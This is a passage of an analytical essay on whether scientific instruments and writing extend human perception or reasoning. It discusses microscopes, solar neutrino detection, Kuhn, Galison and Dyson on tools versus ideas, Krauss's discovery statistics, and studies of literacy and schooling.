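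Hacking's arguments are better because they come from laboratory work. He grants that a microscope doesn't work like an eye. In 1873 Ernst Abbe explained that a microscope forms its image from light diffracted, or bent, by the specimen's fine details, and at least one president of the Royal Microscopical Society concluded that microscopic vision could not be compared with ordinary vision. Hacking thinks the physics matters less than the practice. Building a microscope takes theory, but using one takes very little, and people learn to see with it by doing things under it. A biologist pushes a glass needle into a cell, turns a screw and watches fluid come out at the tip, and in time learns to tell the cell from dirt and diffraction fringes.

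His argument from coincidence concerns dense bodies, small dots that appear in blood platelets under an electron microscope. To find out whether the instrument might have produced them, his mentor Richard Skaer fixed slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square. He photographed them with the electron microscope, then by fluorescence, in which stained parts of the specimen give off light. The dots were in the same squares and the same places in both sets of photographs, although Skaer had expected to prove that they were artifacts. The two processes have almost no physics in common, so it would be a preposterous coincidence if both produced the same false pattern.

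A rough calculation shows how unlikely such a coincidence would be. If five false dots could fall in any of a hundred places, two unrelated instruments would agree on all five about once in 75 million attempts. This figure assumes that the instruments' errors are independent, but both photographs came from the same prepared slice, so anything the preparation had done to the platelets would appear in both. Microbiologists made such an error with mesosomes, folded membranes that they took for parts of bacterial cells from the 1950s until the 1970s, when it became clear that the chemicals used to prepare the cells produced them. The experiment therefore shows that the electron microscope did not produce the dots, which is all that Hacking infers from it, but whether the chemical preparation produced them has to be checked separately.

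The grid also gives Hacking a second argument. Its makers draw it large in pen and ink, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result. A dozen kinds of microscope then show the letters they drew. Hacking says he knows the image is true because people made the grid to be that way. Van Fraassen replied in 1985 that Hacking assumes what he has to prove, because only someone who already trusts microscopes knows that the shrinking worked. *Ground Truth and Virtual Reality* (2022) calls this reply "formally correct yet fundamentally unsatisfying", and both judgments seem right. The grid argument depends on the argument from coincidence. When the two are combined, the agnostic has to suppose that a dozen unrelated processes all turn some shapeless speck into the same alphabet.

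Toon (2014), in *Empiricism for cyborgs*, offers another argument against van Fraassen's limits on what counts as observable. Imagine a Martian whose head contains the equivalent of an eye and a microscope. Most people would say that it sees microbes. Toon argues that a human using a microscope differs only in having part of the apparatus outside the skull, so the human sees microbes too. The argument relies on intuitions about Martians, which become less certain as the imagined apparatus becomes stranger. Toon also acknowledges that if the boundary of the observable moves outward, an empiricist can still refuse to believe in anything beyond the new boundary.

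Van Fraassen says he won't mind very much if readers reject his account for the light microscope, as long as they accept it for the electron microscope.

### The center of the Sun

Dudley Shapere moved much further from van Fraassen than Hacking did, holding that physicists directly observe the center of the Sun. Mosterín (1998), in *Technology-Mediated Observation*, quotes Shapere's 1982 definition, under which something is directly observed if an appropriate receptor receives information from it without interference.

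Shapere's example was an experiment that Raymond Davis began in 1968 in an old gold mine in South Dakota. Nuclear reactions in the Sun's core release neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. Davis filled an underground tank with a liquid rich in chlorine. Very occasionally a neutrino turned a chlorine atom into a radioactive argon atom, and he periodically flushed out the argon and counted it. Light from the core takes many thousands of years to reach the surface and interacts with matter repeatedly on the way, so it carries information only about the surface. Neutrinos, Davis later wrote, take two seconds to leave the Sun and about eight minutes to reach the Earth.

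Mosterín finds several problems with calling this direct observation. The tank could not register direction, so Davis inferred from theory, rather than observed, that his neutrinos came from the Sun. A Japanese detector could tell the direction only after 1987. Davis also counted only about a third of the neutrinos that theory predicted. By the time Mosterín wrote, many specialists suspected that neutrinos change type on the way, and Shapere had classed such changes as interference. If the specialists were right, the observation would fail Shapere's own test. Mosterín could say this only conditionally in 1998, but by 2002 a detector in Sudbury, Canada, had shown that the neutrinos do change type and that their total agrees with the prediction.

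Shapere meant his conditions to be sufficient, not necessary, so Davis may still have observed the core in some other sense. The low count is more interesting than the definition because, like the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, it had two possible explanations. Physicists could have been mistaken about the Sun or about neutrinos, and Davis could not tell which from the tank. His argon count was new information by any standard, but whether it was information about the Sun or about neutrinos remained open for over thirty years.

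### Extrapolation, conversion and augmentation

Humphreys (2004), in *Extending Ourselves*, distinguishes three ways that instruments extend the senses. In extrapolation, an instrument increases the reach of a sense people already have, as Galileo's telescope did with sight. In conversion, it presents to one sense what another could detect, as when a ship's sonar turns echoes into a picture on a screen. In augmentation, it detects something that no human sense responds to. Davis's tank is a very clear example of augmentation.

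The share of inference generally rises from extrapolation to augmentation. A person who looks at Jupiter through a telescope can compare the view with what the naked eye sees, but nobody can compare a neutrino count with anything they have sensed. The light microscope is harder to place, because its results extrapolate sight but, according to Abbe's physics, it does something the eye never does. A polarizing microscope is closer to augmentation, even though its user looks through a similar tube, because it forms images from a property of light that people normally do not see.

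Humphreys uses the classification to draw a parallel between instruments, which expand access to the world, and computer simulation, which expands the ability to work out what mathematical models imply. He thinks the old empiricism, which centers on the unaided human observer, fits neither. The parallel is helpful as long as the two are not treated as the same. A simulation of the Sun's core predicted how many neutrinos Davis should detect, but running it again could not have revealed that two thirds of them would be missing.

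### If every reading needs interpretation

Galileo had to interpret dots and Davis had to interpret argon. If every instrument requires interpretation, it may seem that Hooke's "artificial organs" are aids to inference and that none of them extends perception.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the need to interpret a reading doesn't mean that interpretation could have replaced it. Galileo could not have reasoned about Jupiter's moons if he hadn't seen them through his telescope. Ordinary eyesight also needs interpreting. Mosterín mentions that Columbus thought he was looking at India. If needing interpretation disqualified telescopes, it would also disqualify eyes, and nothing would count as perception.

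Observers often understand the detector long before they understand what it has detected. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays without a theory of what they were. Mosterín gives the example of gamma-ray bursts, which satellites had recorded for years even though nobody knew, when he wrote, what they were or where they came from. Hacking describes the field emission microscope, which makes pictures of large molecules. Its users first believed they were seeing something like shadows. The theory later changed completely, and the pictures turned out to come from diffraction, but people trusted them as much as before. These episodes would be hard to explain if instruments merely drew out the consequences of what their users already believed.

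Interpretation does limit how much of a discovery we can credit to the instrument, especially near the edge of what it can resolve. In 1610 Galileo announced that Saturn was three bodies in a row. Two years later the outer two had vanished, and he could not explain why. In the 1650s Christiaan Huygens worked out that Saturn has a thin ring, which disappears when it is edge-on to the Earth. He had both a better telescope and a better idea, and it isn't obvious that either alone would have been enough. From 1894 Percival Lowell reported canals on Mars, as did several astronomers at reputable observatories. They were observing a real planet, but the canals came from their interpretation of what they saw.

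So the perception view survives in a weaker form, in which instruments provide information that reasoning alone could not. This holds even if van Fraassen is right, because he agrees that instruments produce new phenomena and that these can refute a theory. He doubts whether the phenomena are pictures of tiny things. The perception view fails if it claims that the lens produces the knowledge and the astronomer only reports it.

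## Do new tools or new ideas drive scientific revolutions?

The discoveries of Jupiter's moons and Neptune were single events, whereas in a scientific revolution a whole field changes what it believes and how it works. A few well-chosen cases can't show what usually starts a revolution. Historians have argued about this since the 1960s, mostly over whether it is new ideas or new tools, and in the past few years one researcher has tried to settle the question by counting.

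The distinction between tools and ideas is similar to the one between perception and intelligence, but not identical. An idea that reorganizes known facts improves inference. But tools include telescopes, centrifuges and statistical tests, and of these only the telescope obviously extends the senses.

### Kuhn's revolutions

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian, published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. He held that scientists normally solve puzzles within a paradigm, a shared framework of theory and model solutions that they rarely question. Some puzzles remain unsolved, and if these anomalies become serious enough, the field enters a crisis that ends when a new paradigm replaces the old one. Kuhn also thought that the two sides in a revolution can't strictly compare their claims, because they use the same words with different meanings. Rees (2012), in *The Structure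 of Scientific Revolutions at Fifty*, sums up one consequence: what scientists discover depends largely on the questions they ask, and those questions depend partly on their philosophical commitments.

Observation plays a part in scientific revolutions, since anomalies usually come from measurements. But in Kuhn's account, an anomaly can't overthrow a theory until a rival theory is ready. Mercury's unexplained motion fits this account well, because it counted decisively against Newton's theory only once Einstein had a replacement.

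The historian of physics Peter Galison, in *Practice All the Way Down*, traces Kuhn's theory-first picture of science to the physics that Kuhn himself did. Kuhn spent part of the Second World War calculating how well jammers would work against German radar. His thesis then improved a method of approximating the properties of certain metals, without new instruments or concepts. Galison says that Kuhn came to see the physical sciences "from theory down, not observation up". Other wartime radar laboratories trained people who went on to build new instruments, among them Edward Purcell and Charles Townes. Kuhn's background may explain why he wrote so little about tools, but it doesn't show whether his view is right.

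### Galison's instruments

Galison's *Image and Logic* (1997) tells the history of particle physics through its detectors. Physicists in the image tradition used cloud chambers, bubble chambers and photographic emulsions, which show a particle's track as a picture. Those in the logic tradition used electronic counters, which record whether each particle meets a set condition and count those that do.

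A picture can reveal something unexpected. In 1932 Carl Anderson discovered the positron when he photographed a cloud-chamber track that curved the wrong way for an electron. Paul Dirac's theory already implied such a particle, but Anderson wasn't looking for it. A counter registers only the events it is set to detect, but it can register millions of them a second, which suits it to precise measurement. The physicist Freeman Dyson, writing in The New York Review of Books in 2003, dates the shift from images to logic to about 1980 and says that tools drove progress before and after it.

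Galison's general claim is more moderate than Dyson's summary suggests. *History, Philosophy, and the Central Metaphor* argues that instruments, experiments and theories each have a partly independent history, and that none of them is the only proper standpoint for telling the story. Breaks in theory need not coincide with breaks in equipment. For example, physicists used C. T. R. Wilson's cloud chamber of 1911 both before and after quantum mechanics arrived in the 1920s. If physicists on both sides of a revolution share much of their equipment, they have more common ground than Kuhn's account implies.

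Galison later studied Einstein's theory of relativity, which looks like the hardest case for a historian of tools. The theory depends on what it means for two distant clocks to agree. Dyson recounts that in 1904 the Bern patent office, where Einstein worked, approved fourteen patents on electric clocks and ways of coordinating them. Henri Poincaré, who arrived at nearly the same theory in 1905, worked for the French Bureau of Longitude, which used time signals sent by cable to make maps. Galison concluded that technology, physics and philosophy had merged in both men's minds, and that historians should stop choosing between ideas and objects.

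Dyson disagreed about this case. Einstein and Poincaré knew the same technology and had similar philosophical interests, and their theories predicted the same experimental results. But Poincaré kept the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light waves, and Einstein rejected it. Dyson therefore called the revolution of 1905 idea-driven. His comparison shows what separated Einstein from Poincaré, but not whether either would have developed his theory without the clocks, because both had them.

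### Dyson's count

In most other cases Dyson sided with tools. Rickard's *An excerpt from a Freeman Dyson talk* reproduces his best-known statement of this view. In a span of five hundred years, Dyson counted about twenty tool-driven revolutions and six major concept-driven ones, led by Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Einstein and Freud. Quantum mechanics could be added as a seventh, and he thought Kuhn had used it as his only model. Dyson's distinction is nearly the one between better inference and better perception, since he said that a concept-driven revolution explains old things in new ways, while a tool-driven one discovers new things that have to be explained.

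Dyson's count is weak evidence because he names only two of the twenty tool-driven revolutions, the telescope and the use of X-ray diffraction to find the structure of large molecules, and declines to list the rest. A full list would need a rule for how large a change has to be and another for cases that don't fit neatly under new tools or new ideas. Francis Crick and James Watson worked out the structure of DNA with the help of X-ray images from Rosalind Franklin's work, but she had the images before they had the model, so the images alone were not enough. Darwin explained old facts in a new way, but he had also spent five years on a voyage gathering new ones, with no revolutionary instrument.

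Dyson (2012) was more even-handed in *Is Science Mostly Driven by Ideas or by Tools?* He called Kuhn's and Galison's accounts partial views that were both needed, and thought Kuhn's suited the first half of the twentieth century and Galison's the second. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar replied in Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology* that the subject matters more than the period. He argued that tools lead in chemistry and biology because molecules and cells are too complicated to work out from first principles, while ideas lead in physics. Yet Dyson had said in his talk that most revolutions in physics were tool-driven. A total of about twenty is weak evidence when two scientists who both admire tools disagree about physics, the best-documented case.

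### 761 discoveries

Krauss (2024), in *Redefining the scientific method*, examined a much longer list of 761 major discoveries. It includes all 533 that won a Nobel Prize in science from 1901 to 2022, and 228 others from seven books that list the hundred greatest scientists and their discoveries. He recorded the methods used in each discovery, relying mainly on the publication that announced it. He found that 94% used observation, 81% tested a hypothesis and 75% involved an experiment, but only 71% did all three. He also found that 62% used statistical methods.

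Krauss criticizes the textbook "scientific method" of observing, testing hypotheses and experimenting, which many great discoveries evidently did not follow. He reports that all the prize-winning discoveries used a "sophisticated" method or instrument, and he proposes redefining scientific method as the use of such tools.

In *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, Krauss (2025) traces the origins of over 350 fields and finds that they consistently began with a new method or tool. Statistical techniques, X-ray devices, microscopes and spectrometers each made more than ten fields possible. He concludes that the pace of toolmaking mainly determines how fast new fields appear.

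About a quarter of the fields, however, are the new tool or method, such as laser physics and X-ray crystallography. The finding is true of them by definition, since nobody could have founded X-ray crystallography before the discovery of X-rays. Other cases depend on judgment. Krauss credits randomized controlled trials with starting experimental economics, but Vernon Smith ran experimental markets with his students in the 1950s, and Krauss elsewhere says economists took up randomized trials in the early 2000s.

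The third large study, *Discovery tools* (Krauss, 2026), compares the 149 prize-winning discoveries that were methods or instruments with the other 384. The methods and instruments were more likely to require experiments and to open a new field. The study also identifies the ten tools that did most to make other prize-winning discoveries possible. Their inventors were 34 years old on average, against 39 for other Nobel discoverers, and most of the tools cost less than $1,000 to develop in 2025 prices. Ten tools is a small sample for these averages.

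### What the ten tools do

If tools matter because they extend perception, most of the ten tools Krauss describes should be sensing devices. He doesn't group them by main function, but his descriptions of how they work make this possible.

| Main job | Tools |
|---|---|
| Sensing | Electron microscope, nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrometer, X-ray diffraction |
| Preparing samples | Centrifuge, electrophoresis, partition chromatography, polymerase chain reaction (PCR) |
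| Intervening | Laser (with its forerunner, the maser), particle accelerator |
| Inference | Modern statistics |

The three sensing tools reveal objects too small for light microscopes, the magnetic behavior of atomic nuclei, and the arrangement of atoms in crystals. The centrifuge, electrophoresis and chromatography separate mixtures, and PCR makes millions of copies from a trace of DNA. Lasers and accelerators direct energy or particles at a target.

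Some of these placements are debatable. Theodor Svedberg built his centrifuge to measure the sizes of tiny particles, so it could count as a sensing tool. Surgeons cut with lasers, but physicists also used them to detect gravitational waves in 2015. The list itself could change too. The particle detector was on the edge of the top ten, and Krauss included PCR as a powerful, more recent example. If the detector replaced PCR, the list would have four sensing tools and three for preparing samples.

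A defender of the perception view could object that biologists spin, separate and copy things to learn about them. Krauss describes centrifuges, PCR and chromatography as uncovering data that the senses can't reach directly. If we count by purpose, nine of the ten extend perception, all but statistics. But a centrifuge yields no information until someone examines what is in the tube, and some of the uses on Krauss's list, such as laser surgery and cancer therapy, aren't mainly ways of getting information. Because the count can be three or nine, depending on the definition, it is poor evidence that perception matters most and much better evidence that scientists need several kinds of tool at once.

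The 94% figure has a similar weakness. Krauss counted a paper as using observation whenever it described collecting observational data, whether or not the source of the data was new, but only new sources would support the perception view. The largest share he reports for any one kind of tool is 62%, for statistics, which is an aid to inference.

Krauss's best evidence for the perception view comes from serendipitous discoveries. *Predictable serendipity* (2026) finds that about one in six major discoveries were reported as serendipitous, and that these typically followed soon after a new tool appeared. An improved microscope revealed cells, a discharge tube led to X-rays, and a new spectrograph detected the first planet outside the solar system. Krauss argues that other researchers with the same tools could have made the same discoveries. The perception view predicts that discoveries will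 follow new tools, and it is hard to credit reasoning alone with a discovery that nobody was looking for. But most major discoveries were not reported as serendipitous.

### When mathematics counts as a tool

The finding that every prize-winning discovery used a sophisticated tool is close to guaranteed by Krauss's definition. It covers anything systematic that extends people's "cognitive and sensory abilities", and he explicitly includes mathematics and statistics. Roger Penrose's 1965 proof about black holes involved no direct observation or experiment, but it counts as tool use because Penrose used mathematics. The Nash equilibrium, a concept from game theory, counts too.

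About 45 of the 761 discoveries used no observation. This definition treats them as evidence for the power of tools, because it counts mathematics and statistics as tools, even though they seem to be the best evidence for the power of thought. Only a discovery made without instruments, mathematics or statistics would be an exception, and the Nobel committees have had few of those to reward since 1901.

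Krauss distinguishes tools from observing and hypothesizing because tools are external, so other people can share and reuse them, whereas observing and hypothesizing are largely abilities inside someone's head. In the 2026 study he also excludes theoretical frameworks. His distinction is a reasonable way to separate calculus from a hunch, and Leibniz, who thought of notation as an instrument, would probably have approved. But a total that combines telescopes and proofs can't show whether perception or inference matters more.

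### Looking only at winners

All 761 discoveries were successes, so they can't show how much a new tool raises the chance of a breakthrough. Even if every breakthrough used a sophisticated tool, using one would hardly raise that chance if 99% of forgotten papers used one too. Measuring the effect would require comparing laboratories that had a new tool with similar laboratories that didn't. The comparison of 149 methods with 384 other discoveries can't do this, because both groups won prizes.

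The same problem affects Krauss's case against Kuhn. *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts* reports that scientists have abandoned only 1% of over 750 major discoveries and none of the major methods or fields. Krauss concludes that science mostly accumulates. But people who compile lists of great discoveries tend to leave out those that turned out to be false, such as the supposed planet Vulcan. Kuhn devoted a chapter of his book to this effect, arguing that textbooks hide revolutions by presenting the past as steady progress toward current theory. The survival of methods is more persuasive evidence, and it fits Galison's view that instruments stay in use while theories change.

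Krauss acknowledges that people see only the methods that reach publication. He has also looked beyond famous work, in *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science* (Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann, 2026), which used a machine-learning classifier to sort over 3 million papers from 1980 to 2019. The share whose main contribution was a new method rose from about 20% to 40%. Among the most-cited 1% of papers, that share grew by 0.11 percentage points a year before 1988 and by 3.42 points a year from 1988 to 1991. The classifier was more than 93% accurate, though the authors warn that it could mistake a theoretical paper that introduces a statistical model for a methods paper. A constant error rate would not produce a doubling, but such errors could explain part of it if they became more common as computing vocabulary spread.

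This sample includes papers that hardly anyone cited, and methods papers make up between 30% and 50% at every level of citation, so ordinary scientists put a great deal of work into tools. The study doesn't test whether those tools then cause breakthroughs. Its explanation of the jump also gives little support to the perception view. Krauss and colleagues mention digital instruments and the Human Genome Project, but also cheap personal computers, the World Wide Web and statistical software. The last three mainly help people process and share information already collected.

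### Where tools come from

Krauss argues that the best tools generally come from the practical shortcomings of earlier tools rather than from abstract theory. Several of the ten tools he discusses fit this description. Arne Tiselius developed electrophoresis because the ultracentrifuge had limits and biochemists were struggling to separate proteins. Ernst Ruska's electron microscope overcame the limit on resolution set by the wavelength of visible light.

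X-ray diffraction fits badly with the view that new methods drive discovery. In 1912 Max von Laue, a theorist, reasoned that if X-rays are waves and a crystal is a regular array of atoms, the crystal should scatter the rays into a pattern. His colleagues Walter Friedrich and Paul Knipping did the experiment. The maser relies on stimulated emission, which Einstein had described in 1917. Krauss's own example of method-driven discovery is LIGO, the detector that picked up gravitational waves by measuring a change in distance of a ten-thousandth of a proton's width, but physicists would have had little reason to build anything so sensitive without general relativity.

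Krauss could answer that tools shape which questions and theories people can formulate, as he says in the 2026 study. That seems right, but toolmakers also need theories, just as theorists need results from instruments, and neither group always moves first.

PCR, a tool that Krauss credits with a part in ten major discoveries, owed a good deal to inference. To make it, Kary Mullis needed only a test tube, a few reagents and some heat, which cost no more than a few hundred dollars. Biochemists had known about enzymes that copy DNA since the 1950s, although the short synthetic strands that PCR also requires had only recently become easy to get. The main thing missing was a plan for combining them.

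### Why did nobody build a thermometer?

In *Activation and Alignment*, Sticker (2026) makes a similar argument about the Scientific Revolution. He says that for some fifteen hundred years people had everything they needed to make a thermometer. Hero of Alexandria had described the pneumatics in the first century, glassblowers could make narrow tubes, and astronomers and merchants used numerical scales. Around 1593 Galileo built a thermoscope, which showed air expanding as it warmed, but he treated it as a curiosity. Around 1610 Santorio Santorio, a physician at Padua, added a scale and began measuring fevers. Sticker argues that the technology had hardly changed, but that Santorio found the lack of a measurement intolerable.

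Sticker calls this "activation" and makes it the first of several conditions. Investigators must also become committed enough to stay with a problem, and must turn their methods into something others can learn. Institutions then have to build the new standards into people's jobs, appoint successors who meet them, and direct effort toward particular fields. After comparing Islamic, Chinese and European cases, he concludes that each condition was necessary but none was sufficient, and that all were present together only around Padua and Venice and around Oxford and London. Instruments matter in this account, but they often came after the urge to investigate.

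Sticker's evidence for activation comes from pairs of people who had similar means but got different results. One pair is Galileo and Thomas Harriot, an English mathematician who observed the Moon and Jupiter's moons but published nothing about them. The two were less alike than Sticker suggests. Harriot drew the Moon in the summer of 1609 using a telescope that magnified about six times, and by the end of that year Galileo had one that magnified about twenty times. Harriot didn't record Jupiter's moons until October 1610, months after Galileo had announced them. Galileo's better telescope and earlier start on Jupiter's moons may explain some of what Sticker attributes to activation.

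Sticker's argument also risks circularity, because he recognizes activation by the persistence and precision it is supposed to explain. He points out that Galileo pursued the telescope relentlessly but not the thermoscope, so activation can't simply be another name for a persistent character. That is a fair point about character, but he still has no sign of activation that is independent of the work that followed.

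The thermometer is hard to explain on the perception view, even if Sticker is only partly right about the cause. People went centuries without building a device that would have given them new information, apparently because nobody wanted the information enough. The case doesn't clearly support the intelligence view either, since wanting to measure something is different from reasoning better about it.

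## Did writing and print make people more intelligent?

Sticker's thermometer suggests that habits of mind can matter as much as devices. In the early 1960s several scholars made the broader claim that writing had changed how people reason about everything. If they were right, writing would be the best historical example of a technology that extended intelligence, because it would have improved a general capacity and not just one skill.

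The psychologist Olson, in *Language, literacy, mind*, calls this the "literacy hypothesis". The classicist Eric Havelock gave one version of it in *Preface to Plato* (1963). He argued that people in early Greece kept their laws and customs in verse, because verse is easy to remember, and learned it by reciting it and identifying with its heroes. In his account, the alphabet freed them from memorizing, so they could stand back from the words and ask what justice is. In the same year, the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt connected alphabetic writing to the rise of history and formal logic. Walter Ong, a Jesuit scholar of literature, went furthest, arguing in *Orality and Literacy* (1982) that literate people think differently even when they are talking.

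In *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), Goody and Watt were more careful than many of their followers. They rejected the idea that literate and non-literate peoples differ in innate mental ability, and doubted that anyone could establish how much the alphabet had contributed to Greek thought.

### What a page makes possible

The Tiv people of Nigeria settled court disputes by citing genealogies about twelve generations deep, so British officials wrote the genealogies down. Forty years later, the Tiv said the written lists were wrong, while new officials trusted them. According to Goody and Watt, neither side realized that the Tiv had been adjusting their genealogies all along to match changing relations between living groups. The Gonja of northern Ghana also changed their account of the past. Around 1900, they said the founder of their state had seven sons, one for each division whose chief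 could become ruler. Sixty years later, after two of the divisions had disappeared, they said he had five sons.

In both cases people noticed the change only because somebody had written down the earlier version. Goody and Watt think that writing had this effect in Greece on a much larger scale. The Greeks wrote down the Homeric poems between about 750 and 650 BC, and within a century or two other writers were attacking them. Xenophanes objected that the gods of Homer and Hesiod behaved disgracefully. Hecataeus called the stories of the Greeks "many and in my opinion ridiculous". A reader can put two conflicting tales side by side, without having to remember the details from one telling to the next.

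Goody's later book *The Domestication of the Savage Mind* (1977) extended the argument to lists and tables. A cook can talk about tomatoes for years without deciding whether they are fruits or vegetables, but somebody writing a list of each has to decide. A table's rows and columns also create cells for combinations that nobody may have thought about. Dmitri Mendeleev left gaps in his periodic table and predicted the properties of several elements that chemists found later.

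Writing helps people follow long arguments because a reader who gets lost can go back to the premise, while a listener has to interrupt the speaker. Goody and Watt found it hard to believe that anyone could have composed or fully understood Plato's *Republic* in purely oral form. They may have underestimated trained memory. Pāṇini's grammar of Sanskrit consists of nearly 4,000 terse, interlocking rules, and scholars still disagree about whether he used writing to compose it.

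Plato had doubts about writing. In his *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warns the inventor of writing that it will make people forgetful and give them only the appearance of wisdom. Socrates adds that a reader who questions a written text gets only the same words again. The king's contrast between wisdom and its appearance resembles Nielsen's distinction between tools that change people's thinking and tools that only store answers for them.

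All these mechanisms are plausible, but the Greek evidence for them is weak. It rests mostly on timing in one society, which was also becoming richer and more urban and borrowing ideas from its neighbors. To find out how writing affects reasoning, researchers need to compare people who can read with people who can't.

### Luria's villagers

The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria made such a comparison in Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan. *On One Expedition for the Study of Cognitive Processes* (Khan, 2014) dates the fieldwork to 1931 and 1932, when the government was introducing collective farms and literacy classes there. Luria explains in *The Making of Mind* that he chose the region because its sharp cultural contrasts gave him the best chance of detecting changes in how people think. Uzbekistan had a long tradition of mathematics, medicine and poetry, yet most of its peasants were illiterate.

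In one task Luria showed villagers pictures of a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log, and asked which three belonged together. He was looking for the three tools. Many illiterate villagers refused to leave out the log, since a saw is no use without something to cut. By his count, 21 of 26 illiterate peasants grouped objects by how people use them together, while all 12 young people with a year or two of schooling grouped them by category.

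He also used syllogisms, arguments in which two premises imply a conclusion. He told villagers that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. Then he asked what color the bears there are. One man answered that he had seen only black bears, and that he would believe an old man who had been there and seen a white one, but could not say himself. According to *A reproduction of Luria's expedition to central Asia*, one of the major results was that illiterate people's reasoning stayed tied to concrete, real-life situations.

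The man's answer is itself a reasonable inference. He declined to say because he had not seen the bears or heard about them from a reliable witness. Schoolchildren constantly practice treating a stranger's premises as true for the sake of argument, but he refused to do so. His refusal in the interviews does not show that he was incapable of it.

Ong relied heavily on Luria's interviews as evidence about life without writing. But the villagers who could read had also been to classes, and many worked on collective farms, where they had to plan with strangers and deal with officials. This mixture suited Luria, who wanted to study the whole social change, but it makes the interviews poor evidence about writing alone.

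### Letters from Vai country

The American psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found a place where people learned to read and write outside school. The Vai of Liberia have their own script, which they invented about 150 years before the study. Between 20 and 25 percent of Vai men could read and write it, and they learned it from each other, without professional teachers. They used it for letters, business accounts and lists of who gave what at funerals.

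Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Literacy without Schooling*, first gave more than 700 adults questionnaires and tests, including sorting and reasoning tasks like those other psychologists had used to argue that writing promotes abstract thought. People with more years of formal schooling did better, but men who could read the Vai script did not differ significantly on these tasks from men who could not read at all. The researchers then tested knowledge about language, such as the ability to define words and explain what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence. Readers of the script did slightly better on a few of these tasks. But people who did well on one were hardly more likely to do well on another, so there was little sign of a single underlying ability that literacy could have improved.

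Scribner and Cole then looked at how Vai readers used their script and designed tests of the skills involved. In one, they taught people a simple racing game on a striped board, then asked them to explain it to someone who had never played and to dictate a letter about it to someone far away. Men who knew the script gave much more information in both cases. They also tended to begin by saying what sort of game it was, just as Vai letter writers are expected to begin by stating their business.

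The researchers designed another test after watching people read. Vai script leaves no spaces between words and doesn't mark tone, which can change a word's meaning, so readers say strings of syllables aloud in different ways until they make sense. The researchers played recordings of sentences spoken slowly, with pauses either between words or between syllables. Advanced readers understood and repeated the sentences with pauses between syllables better than everyone else, including less experienced readers, but experience with the script made no difference when the pauses came between words.

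People chose whether to learn the script, so some of the specific gains could have arisen because the best explainers may have been more likely to learn it. The same bias makes the negative result more convincing. If cleverer men were more likely to learn the script, those who learned it should have scored higher on the general tests even if the script had no effect, but they didn't. Spinuzzi (2018), in notes on Scribner and Cole's 1981 book, reports that they drew the same conclusion there, that literacy without schooling had no general effect on logic. Grammar was the exception, probably because Vai readers often discussed what counts as good Vai.

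Scribner and Cole pointed out that the Vai used writing for only a few purposes. In a society where people also use it to criticize texts, keep laws and write to strangers, the skills that come with writing might spread across so many tasks that they become hard to distinguish from a general ability. So their study refutes the claim that learning to read and write is enough to make people reason abstractly, but it leaves open the weaker thesis that the gains come from the schools, libraries and habits of criticism that writing makes possible.

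### An eye for an ear

The Canadian literary scholar Marshall McLuhan instead described every medium as an extension of some part of the body, in *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962) and *Understanding Media* (1964). The wheel extends the foot, clothing extends the skin and the book extends the eye. He argued that extending one sense upsets its balance with the others, and wrote that the phonetic alphabet gave people "an eye for an ear". He thought print then strengthened the habit of taking things one at a time in a uniform order, and that this habit encouraged individualism, the assembly line and nationalism. Goody, in *Technologie de l'intellect*, found McLuhan's work somewhat extravagant and said that he and Watt owed more to Havelock and to the economic historian Harold Innis.

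McLuhan used "extension" to mean more than extending perception in this report's sense, since he included the wheel, which gives nobody new information. His claims about nationalism are hard to test. China had printed books centuries before Gutenberg, but a defender of McLuhan can reply that Chinese writing is not an alphabet. He also never said how to measure the balance of the senses. Part of the theory can still be tested, because it implies that learning to read should change how people process sights and sounds, strengthening sight at the expense of hearing.

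A brain-imaging study found that learning to read extended perception, but not that it extended intelligence. Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, scanned 63 adults in Portugal and Brazil. Ten were illiterate, 22 had learned to read as adults, and 31 had gone to school as children. Including people who had learned as adults allowed the researchers to separate the effects of reading from those of early schooling. The better people read, the more strongly a region on the lower left side of the brain responded to writing. Better readers' visual areas also responded more strongly to pictures, and the areas that process visual input first responded more to horizontal patterns, which occupy the part of the visual field where readers see lines of text.

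In a brain region that processes the sounds of speech, the response to spoken sentences was roughly twice as strong in literate participants as in illiterate ones. The researchers found competition within vision, not between vision and hearing. At the site that responds to writing, good readers had somewhat weaker responses to faces and checkerboards. The weaker response to faces appeared mainly in people who had been to school as children. The study didn't test whether readers are worse at recognizing faces.

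Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, followed ten six-year-olds through their first year of school, scanning each child six or seven times. Letters mostly took over patches of cortex that had responded weakly to pictures of tools, and did not displace responses to faces. With only ten children, the study would have missed small losses in those responses.

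Most of the changes that Dehaene and colleagues found also occurred in people who learned to read as adults, so these changes don't depend on a sensitive period in childhood. The changes affect how the brain handles print and speech, and they don't show that anyone reasoned better. In the same experiment, illiterate and literate people had similar brain activity when they heard instructions to do simple sums.

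### What school does to test scores

In Liberia, higher scores were associated with schooling rather than with knowing a script, but people who do well on tests also tend to stay in school longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) pooled studies that had tried to separate cause from effect. It used 142 estimates from 42 datasets with over 600,000 participants, and converted each estimate to points on the IQ scale, which has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

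| Type of study | Gain in IQ points per extra year of schooling |
|---|---|
| Later scores compared among people with similar earlier scores | 1.2 |
| Laws that made pupils stay in school longer | 2.1 |
| Children born just before and after the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 |

The laws are the clearest evidence, because pupils didn't choose when the law would change. Norway, for example, raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in different places. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* cites an estimate that each extra year of school under this reform raised young men's scores on the army's test by 3.7 points. The figure of 5.2 comes from children of about ten, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that checked whether such gains last into adulthood.

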